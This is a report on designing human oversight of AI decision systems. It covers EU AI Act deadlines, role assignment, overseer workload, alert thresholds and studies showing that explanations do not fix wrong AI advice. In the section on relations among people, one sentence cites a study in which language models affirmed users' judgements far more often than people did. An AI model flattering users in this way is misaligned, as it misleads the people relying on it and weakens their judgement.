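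These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as reasons.

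Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, so it would cover the city's aid system. For systems that are regulated products or their safety components, such as many medical devices, the articles apply from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer direct obligations, and that the Commission must write comparable requirements into the machinery rules instead.

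The Act applies to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. If a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. For example, if the city installs its aid system in early 2027 and keeps the same design, it has until August 2030 to comply, but a significant redesign in 2028 would bring the duties forward. A private employer whose recruitment tool dates from 2027 and stays unchanged might never come under the high-risk rules for it.

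The city would be unwise to wait because of the delay. Families can lose aid in 2027 just as they can in 2030, and a purchase contract signed now may determine whether the city has an override function or access to the data it needs for audits.

### Why adding a person doesn't change the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. Once a system is classed as high-risk, however, the rules require human involvement.

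The city's system would therefore be high-risk no matter how many files a caseworker read. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from this category, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a recommendation about aid would not become such a task just because a caseworker signed it.

The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. In *Draft EU guidelines clarify when AI systems are high-risk* (2026), Jones Day expects supervisory authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark, although the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The draft covers only classification. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, which would more directly help someone designing oversight.

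In British data protection law, by contrast, a person's involvement can change which rules apply. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the organisation must inform that person and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Those particular safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

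The word "meaningful" partly addresses Green's complaint that an agency can escape rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person in the process, since an adviser who clicked through the computer's results without considering them should not count. But it is difficult to prove whether an adviser considered the results. An adviser who accepts 99% of them may have thought about each one or about none, and the override rate alone is not enough to tell which.

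The two regimes also work at different points. Article 14 begins with the provider's design, before anyone uses the system, while the British rule concerns how an organisation reached a particular decision. The EU's own rule on solely automated decisions, in the General Data Protection Regulation, applies alongside the AI Act. For design purposes, the British safeguards have a clear advantage because they involve the affected person. A family that knows its own income may notice an error that the caseworker, the analyst and the technician all missed.

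### The European standard on human oversight

European standards are supposed to fill in the technical detail that Article 14 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains that authorities then have to show that the system does not comply, rather than the provider having to show that it does. The presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

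The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted "an exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A year later they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). The rest were still in development.

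One of these is the standard on human oversight, drafted as prEN 18229-3:2026. It was originally going to share a document with logging and transparency but is now separate. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the German standards body released the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Because it is a draft, as the "pr" in its name indicates, it gives no presumption of conformity.

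DIN sells the full draft but publishes the table of contents for free. Its headings include reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These headings only name topics and shouldn't be read as requirements. For example, a heading on testing doesn't establish who has to test, how often, or what result is good enough. The committee may also still change the text after the comments.

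In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An international standard with guidance on human oversight is also in preparation, and its draft was open for comment until February 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). An organisation that designs its oversight today therefore has to work from the Act, with help from guides like AESIA's, and leave room to adjust later.

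### Deciding whether people can do the job

Before appointing overseers, the organisation should check whether the people named in its list of harms could prevent those harms. An overseer needs to see a sign of the harm, understand it and act while action still helps. If any of these is impossible, training and a better job description will not fix the plan. AESIA acknowledges that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and holds that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its other checks must be.

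The city can test its plan on a small scale. Suppose it gives caseworkers 400 recommended refusals that experts have already checked, of which 32 are wrong. The caseworkers catch 16. At that rate, 120 of the year's 240 errors would get through, twice as many as the city is willing to accept. Because the trial is small, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about a third and two thirds, but even two thirds is below the necessary 75%.

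The city can first give the caseworkers more time or better documents and repeat the trial. If they still fall short, it can change what the system does.

**Technical limits** stop the system from producing outputs that people struggle to check. Suppose 140 of the 240 errors occur because the income data are more than three months old. The provider can block the system from recommending refusal in those cases, so that caseworkers decide them from the family's documents. If caseworkers still catch half of the other 100 errors, 50 get through, which leaves room for ten mistakes in the cases they decide by hand. The city would have to run another trial to confirm this, because the errors from old data may have been the easy ones to spot.

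**Narrower use** takes the system out of some decisions. The city could let it recommend aid but never refusal, and have caseworkers decide the other 3,000 applications themselves. At 40 minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of work a year, or a little more than one full-time job. But a caseworker who knows that the system did not recommend aid may treat that as a recommendation to refuse. The city could avoid this by mixing in applications that the system would have recommended for aid and hiding its result in all of them.

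The remaining choice is **no deployment**. To judge it, the city needs to know how many families its caseworkers wrongly refuse without AI. If they wrongly refuse 100 a year, a system that leads to 120 wrongful refusals would make things worse, and the city should not use it. If they wrongly refuse 200, the same system would lead to 80 fewer wrongful refusals, even though it misses the city's goal of 60. The city might then reasonably decide that the goal was too ambitious for the first year.

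For a high-risk system in the EU, though, outperforming unaided staff may not be enough. In Article 14, the words "when technically feasible" apply to the duty to build measures into the system, but not to the basic requirement that people can effectively oversee it. On a literal reading, a system that nobody can effectively oversee fails that requirement, however accurate it is. A provider could reply that measures need only be proportionate, and that limits on the system combined with regular audits count as effective oversight where nobody could react to single outputs in time. That seems reasonable for a pump that adjusts insulin every few minutes, but it is much harder to defend for an aid office that could have a person read the file before a family goes without money.

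## Assigning roles and authority

A caseworker who corrects one wrong refusal usually can't see that the system treats a whole group of families unfairly. An analyst who can see this may lack the authority to switch the system off. When an organisation assigns roles, it has to make sure that, for each harm, somebody can notice it and also has the authority to act on it.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

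Gaube and colleagues argue that most organisations need at least three kinds of oversight: real-time, systemic and compliance. Real-time overseers can correct, override or halt individual outputs. Systemic overseers follow results over days or weeks and change the causes of recurring errors, which may be the AI system, the way staff use it or the time they have. Compliance overseers check the system and its use against laws and contracts and can enforce them, for example by requiring developers to retrain a model.

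One of their worked examples is a company that uses AI in hiring. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, though she may ignore them. Transcription is the weak point because errors can lower an applicant's score. Poor sound causes errors, and they are more common for applicants whose first language isn't English.

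| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
| Watches | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents in single interviews | Technical benchmarks and scores across groups of applicants | Reported problems, to judge whether they amount to unfair treatment |
| May change | Can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself | Can warn the others and stop the scoring | Can warn the others, stop the scoring and propose a remedy |
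| Reports to | Technician and compliance officer | Hiring manager and compliance officer | Hiring manager and technician |

Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, and 150 of them speak English as a second language. The software gets 20% of their words wrong, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. A manager who watches 20 videos a week sees about three of these applicants and perhaps one very bad transcript. She can help that applicant, but she has no reason to suspect a pattern. The technician can see the pattern only if her dashboard separates the groups, because the average error rate across all applicants is 6%, which looks harmless.

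### Who has to stop the system

Gaube and colleagues documented this example by filling in a template for the tasks, people, authority and procedures of each kind of oversight. This exposed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves a problem to the others. They attribute the risk to "two formally designated overseers" in the main text but list three in the appendix, so even a careful description can leave some doubt about who is in charge.

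The completed template suggests how the risk arises. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring, but no threshold requires either of them to. All three overseers act at their own discretion. They report problems to one another, and the template names no senior manager who has to respond.

In the example above, the manager might notice a garbled transcript, assess that applicant herself and report the problem. The technician sees the gap between the groups but isn't sure it counts as discrimination, so she refers it to the compliance officer. He assumes she would have stopped the scoring if the gap were serious, and asks for more data. Over another month, 150 more people receive unreliable scores, although all three employees did roughly what their job descriptions required.

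The company could prevent this by giving each decision to one person. For example, it could require the technician to stop the scoring within a day if the error rate for any group of at least 50 applicants is more than double the rate for the others. The compliance officer would then decide when scoring may resume, and the manager would reassess the applicants whom the faulty scores disadvantaged. A fixed threshold also protects the technician from having to defend a personal judgement to colleagues who want to fill their vacancies.

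### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Naming an overseer and setting a threshold are of little use if the overseer can't do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, all of which organisations can undermine. As summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risks, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The EDPS describes the third condition more broadly as agency, which includes freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences.

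An overseer may have the power to correct one output but not the system that produced it. The hiring manager is in this position, which is acceptable only because the technician can stop the scoring. The external advisers in England's exam-grading case had no power over the algorithm.

**Access to relevant information.** Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had controls but didn't know enough about an automated system that could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS reports that limited transparency and inadequate training left them struggling to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Showing people a system's output doesn't ensure that they understand it. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges could see a tool's scores for the risk of severe violence by a partner, but reportedly they often lacked the training to interpret them.

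Human overseers need the freedom to act. Content moderators, who often work for subcontractors of large technology companies, review material that software has flagged as harmful. They may have only seconds for each item, which can show graphic violence or child abuse, and many get no counselling. A moderator may know the rules and have the right controls but be too exhausted to use either well. Fear can have a similar effect, as in the Polish job centres, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

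An overseer needs **fitting intentions**, which means wanting to reduce the risk to the people affected. Most overseers probably start out wanting this, but their employer can easily give them a stronger reason to do something else.

### Throughput targets and company interests

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Many such discrepancies can be innocent. Someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claims benefits in the second half averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. An honest claim looks like fraud if an official compares that average with the fortnights in which the person reported no income.

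Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but many sent notices without properly reviewing them. Internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

An invented example shows how strong that pressure can be. Suppose an employee has to process 40 notices in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes half an hour. To meet the target, she could check 15 properly and approve the other 25 in about a minute each. If she checks every notice properly, she finishes only 16. Her manager sees the missed target that evening, but a wrongful debt may come to light only months later, if the recipient manages to contest it. Training her to spot errors would change very little. The office has to lower the target, or drop it and judge her work by the accuracy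 of a sample of her decisions.

An organisation can also influence overseers without setting any target. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

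The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had advice from a fair model, some from a generic model and some had none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

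The warning made little difference, because the professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and their advice shifted choices against women and Italians. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair models, that bias disappeared but bias over nationality remained.

The professionals did not always follow the AI, however. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI's overall grade for that applicant was two points higher than for the other. Their own preferences for a gender or nationality influenced them as much with AI as without it. The professionals therefore let some of the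 AI's bias through and added their own.

Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason. When their company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. This evidence is much weaker than the experimental results because it comes from a few volunteers. But the explanation is plausible, and a hiring manager with no other instructions will probably assume that her employer cares most about performance.

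The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could state in the overseer's role description that fair treatment takes priority over filling a vacancy quickly, and protect overseers who act on this. Someone else should review the overrides, because an override can correct the AI's bias or reflect the overseer's own.

### Users, separate overseers and teams

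The person who uses the system is usually the cheapest overseer and often the best informed. In some jobs, she is the only possible overseer. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic controllers whose software predicts flight paths and suggests ways to avoid collisions. Each time a controller accepts or overrides a suggestion, she also oversees the software. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a separate reviewer would often be too late.

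But users have other goals. The hiring manager answers to her group leader for filling posts quickly, and every applicant she assesses herself slows her down. A separate overseer has no posts to fill, but she costs money and knows less about the job. The company can combine the two by leaving individual scores to the manager and asking someone else to check a random sample of her decisions, including the overrides. Checking 40 applicants a month at 15 minutes each would take ten hours.

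Adding people to the same task helps less than one might expect. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors. A second, equally good reviewer would raise the total to 84 if their misses were independent, but in practice both tend to miss the same difficult errors. If half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while half are hard and each catches 30%, one reviewer still catches 60 but two catch only 75. The gain can almost vanish if each reviewer also relies on the other and becomes less careful. If each catches only 40%, the two together find 64 errors even when their misses are independent, compared with 60 for one careful reviewer working alone.

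The EDPS describes two ways to use a second reviewer. The second reviewer can check the first reviewer's decision, which leaves room for reflection, or both can judge the case without knowing the other's decision, which prevents the first judgement from influencing the second. Separate judgements also make it harder to leave the work to a colleague. Larger teams also need a clear division of tasks. In the air traffic example, supervisors watch the workload across several sectors of airspace while controllers watch their own. Even so, Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between supervisors and controllers as a way for oversight to fail.

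The organisation also has to choose between experts in the task and specialists in AI. A hiring manager can hear that an applicant gave a good answer even when the transcript is nonsense, but she probably can't tell whether a 20% error rate is normal for the software or a sign of a faulty update. An AI specialist could interpret the error rate but probably couldn't judge the answer. Individual outputs should therefore usually go to someone who knows the task, like the bird experts who could tell when the AI had named the wrong species.

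Systemic oversight needs knowledge of both the domain and AI. In the air traffic example, the system logs the wind estimates and other intermediate steps behind each prediction. Air traffic experts can use these logs to trace why a prediction was wrong, and developers work with controllers on the changes. If a company can afford only one AI specialist, it should at least have her meet regularly with people who use the tool.

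### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming her protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Giving a person the role of last-minute rescuer makes this outcome more likely. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US investigators found that the distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that she was paying attention. She is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely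 needs help, which people are known to do badly, and it should have expected attention to lapse.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that when a process depends on a human contribution, its failures often have causes outside that person's control, and it warns against making the person a scapegoat. If a controller misses a critical alert and an accident follows, the EDPS suggests that investigators should ask why the system left her with an unmanaged load of alerts and why the procedures didn't help her act in time, rather than why she failed to stop the accident.

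An organisation can deal with much of this before anything goes wrong by holding people responsible only for what they could have seen and changed. The hiring manager should answer for ignoring a warning about poor sound, but not for a gap between groups that appeared only on the technician's dashboard. If the company gave the technician no time to look at that dashboard, whoever planned her work is responsible. Freeing overseers from all responsibility would also be a mistake because, as in the hiring example, everyone could then assume that a problem belongs to someone else.

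### What the work is like

People who understand their role may still perform it badly if the work is tedious or seems pointless. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience, in four groups, to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing the result with the AI's grade. They knew their job was to oversee the system, but one said the format of the answers made her return to old habits. They found the regrading inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Afterwards they suggested concentrating on answers where the AI was more likely to be wrong, or where an error could make a student fail. Two groups designed a screen with no "accept" button for individual tests, because such a button suggests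 that the overseer has to approve each one.

These participants worked for only 20 minutes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* follows eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors read anonymised conversations, at least five a week, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but called the task boring and "like a chore".

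The tutors mainly complained that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The comments had little effect because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first, so the team used them only once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors also disagreed about what good behaviour was. One of them noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

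In the same week, the researchers changed the tutors' software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. The tutors had already been sharing anonymised examples through private channels. They could also send messages to students, which some found a more direct way to help. In questionnaires, all but one said they felt more competent after the changes, though they still doubted that their comments mattered.

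The study covered eight people on one course and measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Still, the tutors' doubts were reasonable, and a better screen could not have removed them. An organisation that asks people for corrections should tell them what happened to those corrections, even if the developers rejected them. It should also agree on examples of good and bad outputs before the work starts, which would have spared the tutors some uncertainty.

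### Loss of skill

People who oversee automated work can also lose the skills that oversight requires. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Gaube and colleagues add that people who rely on AI get less practice and may have less reason to become experts.

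The best-known evidence from medicine comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

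That is a worrying drop, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The researchers compared results before and after these centres introduced the tool, but had no comparison with centres that never introduced it. The patients in the two periods were different people, and something else at the centres may have changed. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they noticed the tool's mistakes. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who can't find a polyp unaided won't notice that the tool has missed it.

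A clinic that takes the risk seriously could have doctors perform some examinations without the tool, to keep in practice and to measure their skill. It would have to pool the results, because at the rates in the Polish study, a doctor who examines 40 patients without AI would find adenomas in about 11 of them before the drop and nine after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients examined without the tool would also lose whatever benefit it provides. Simulated cases avoid that problem, though they may be a poor substitute for the real examination.

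### Relations among people

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relations among people than on the relation between an AI system and the person assigned to oversee it. On her account, professional expertise is shared among colleagues and develops as they compare cases, ask for advice and disagree, so a professional who works alone with an AI system gradually loses some of the expertise needed to oversee it.

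Banks worries that AI makes such conversations rarer. A confident score or a fluent answer can make asking a colleague seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

Her essay is a theoretical argument and doesn't test whether closer relations make overseers catch more errors. The tutors' experience fits it fairly well, since they looked for ways to discuss cases before anyone provided one. Robodebt is harder to fit, because the relationship between staff and their managers also shaped oversight there, but made it worse. Good relations also don't settle who may stop a system. The hiring company's three overseers could get on well and still wait for one another to act.

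Banks is more persuasive about the people a list of roles leaves out. She includes developers, whose help users need to understand and repair a system, and the people affected by its decisions. In the hiring company, an applicant who could read her own transcript would probably spot a garbled answer faster than any of the three overseers.

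## Deciding what information each overseer sees

An applicant can spot a garbled transcript because she remembers what she said. The hiring manager can spot it only if she can play the recording, and the technician only if her software compares transcripts with recordings. The designer therefore has to decide what each overseer sees, and also how strong the evidence must be before an overseer objects.

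### Ability and threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal, such as a quiet tone, from noise. The theory separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from her threshold, which is the amount of evidence she needs before she objects. (Langer and colleagues call the ability "sensitivity", a word that doctors use for the catch rate alone.)

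Suppose one caseworker in the city's trial catches 16 of the 32 wrong refusals and objects to 18 of the 368 correct ones. Her colleague catches 26 and objects to 74. The colleague looks better if the city counts errors caught, and worse if it counts correct decisions, of which she makes 320 against 366. The usual measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), uses both rates:

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

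Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.6. Both caseworkers score about 1.7, so they are about equally good at telling wrong refusals from correct ones and differ mainly in how readily they object. Telling the more cautious caseworker to object more readily would probably just make her results more like her colleague's. To catch more errors without overturning more correct refusals, she needs better information, more time or more training.

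The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. In simplified form, an overseer should object when the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one, where

β = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

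In the trial there were 11.5 correct refusals for each wrong one. If the city considers it five times as bad to refuse a family in need as to pay a family that doesn't qualify, β is 11.5 ÷ 5, or 2.3. If missing payslips were three times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones, a missing payslip would be reason enough to object, because 3 is greater than 2.3. If the city considered the two mistakes equally bad, β would be 11.5 and the caseworker would need much more evidence.

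Caseworkers won't work out the threshold for an objection on every file, so the councillors can decide how bad each mistake is, and the caseworkers' manager can use their decision to put together example files that only just justify an objection. Without these examples, each caseworker sets her own threshold, so a family's chances depend on which caseworker reviews its file.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, where an overseer also needs a standard of fairness. For example, a hiring manager might call a score unfair if an equally good answer from someone else would have scored higher, or if the software makes more mistakes for one group than for another. She could check the first standard by comparing two recordings, but for the second she needs the technician's data. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts users to scores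 that may be unfair. It suggests that the monitor could improve oversight but doesn't measure whether it does.

### How many alerts are right

An office that can't read every output closely may use software to flag suspicious ones. Suppose the office handles 10,000 outputs a month, of which 100 are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 90 wrong outputs and 495 correct ones, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right.

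The office can change the alert's threshold. The table shows the effect of doing so, assuming that the alert's ability to tell cases with a problem from cases without one stays the same (a d′ of 2.9) and that each alert takes six minutes to check.

| False-alarm rate | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% | 17 |
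| 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 59 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% | 109 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the bottom one flags five more errors and adds 495 false alerts, or 99 for each extra error. According to the formula for β, the top row is best if a missed error is about eight times as bad as a false alert, the middle row if it is about 58 times as bad, and the bottom row if it is about 168 times as bad. It is worth wasting six minutes to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to catch a misspelt street name.

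In pharmacies, the case for a low threshold is strong. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that a false alarm about a pill causes a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. It also cites research in which false alarms usually damaged trust less than misses did. But few of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues found their tool's false alarms acceptable.

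Staff time is another limit. If the office has only 40 hours a month, it can check 400 of the 585 alerts in the middle row. A random 400 would include about 62 errors. The stricter alert in the top row would lead staff to 73 errors in 17 hours. A more sensitive alert can therefore catch fewer errors when staff don't have time to check every alert.

Whichever row the office chooses, some errors get no alert. In the middle row, the 9,415 outputs without an alert contain ten errors. The office should have someone read a random sample of these outputs, but with only about one error per 940 outputs, this will mostly reveal serious gaps in the alert rather than individual mistakes. Complaints and appeals can reveal some of the other errors.

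An alert can also give a person too much information. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* compares two kinds of AI signal given to people playing a game. Signals that supplied the answer improved the immediate move most, but players then made more mistakes on later moves without AI. Signals that only prompted players to pay attention helped less at first but led to stronger play afterwards. Playing a game is very different from working in an aid office, but the result is a reason to try alerts that read "check the date of the income data" before ones that read "approve".

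### Making sure overseers can see and understand the warning signs

Gaube and colleagues set out three preconditions for successful monitoring. The overseer must have access to the information that could reveal a problem (which they call a cue), notice it, and interpret it correctly.

A cue is unavailable if the software hides it, delays it or scatters it across several systems. In the aid office, the caseworker might see a family's income but not the date of the figure, which is stored in a register she can't open. So she can't know that the father lost his job after the last update. The remedy is to show the date beside the income and let her open the register entry.

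An experiment in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) illustrates how much such context can matter. Participants made a decision before seeing the one made by an AI "mission computer", which was always right in this phase. Participants who had information about conditions in the simulated world matched the computer's decision 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who lacked that information.

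Supervisors mostly see summaries. Gaube and colleagues cite empirical work by Narayanan and Feigh (2026) on how summarised information and dependence on AI affect people who supervise decision-making teams. A summary can hide large differences between caseworkers. If ten caseworkers each override 8% of the system's recommendations, the supervisor sees an override rate of 8%. She sees the same rate if nine of them override 2% and the tenth overrides 62%. She needs the rate for each caseworker and a way to open the cases behind it, but she doesn't need every file.

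Overseers can only use information they notice. A caseworker who reads a page in two minutes might miss the date of the income data if it is the 30th field. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear interfaces, alerts ranked by priority and training that directs attention to the right cues. The software could move the date to the top of the page whenever it is more than three months old. But highlighting some information may lead people to look less closely at the rest, as the mammogram readers seem to have done when their tool missed a cancer. Highlighting facts about the case, such as an old date, is therefore safer than highlighting only the passages that support the system's recommendation.

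The caseworker may also notice the date but wrongly disregard it, for example because the last ten families with old data turned out to have unchanged incomes. A written standard helps by requiring her to phone the family and ask for this month's payslip when income data are more than three months old. Feedback on earlier cases also helps, by showing her how often old data led to a wrongful refusal.

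Many organisations rely on general warnings or training to help overseers interpret AI output, and the evidence for these is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that such warnings made participants less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. But a warning made little difference to the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues studied. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent. A caseworker also can't learn from a general warning which files may contain an error.

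### What explanations do

Designers often hope that a reviewer will spot a wrong output if the system explains how it got there. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and chose an antidepressant for each. Twelve came with a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model, and the researchers made a third of these wrong. Specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

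| What the clinician saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.36 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.38 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.30 |
| Wrong recommendation, with an empty "placebo" explanation | 0.31 |
| Wrong recommendation, with the parts of the patient's history behind it | 0.26 |
| Wrong recommendation, with prescribing rules from experts | 0.33 |

The recommendations alone would have scored 0.67, far higher than the clinicians scored with or without them. No explanation brought the clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation back to their unaided score. The explanation that highlighted the patient's history produced the lowest score, significantly below that of unaided clinicians. However, its confidence interval overlaps with those of the other explanations, so it may have been no worse than they were.

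Knowing about AI did not help either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to be more confident and score lower. The patients were invented and the simulated model was wrong unusually often, so we can infer little about a real clinic from the exact scores.

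*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same result in hiring. In five experiments, 1,403 students and personnel staff judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job. A quarter of the AI advice was wrong. Three of the experiments, with 791 students, tested explanations. Participants judged 71% to 73% of the applicants correctly without advice, but only 61% to 63% with wrong advice.

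Two of these experiments used heatmaps, which coloured the words in a CV that most influenced the system. Participants had one minute per CV in one experiment and unlimited time in the other. The third experiment used bars to show how well an applicant met each criterion. A bar was green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red otherwise. If every bar was green but the system called the applicant unsuitable, something was clearly wrong. Neither method helped participants reject wrong advice, and the bars even made them more confident when the advice was wrong.

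Two newer studies support this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed.

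Help that a reviewer can check seems more promising. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies how people review court cases in which the person sued has not responded. Reviewers had to verify details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, and an assistant gave them answers with citations. In 204 paired comparisons, reviewers with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it. They also made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address.

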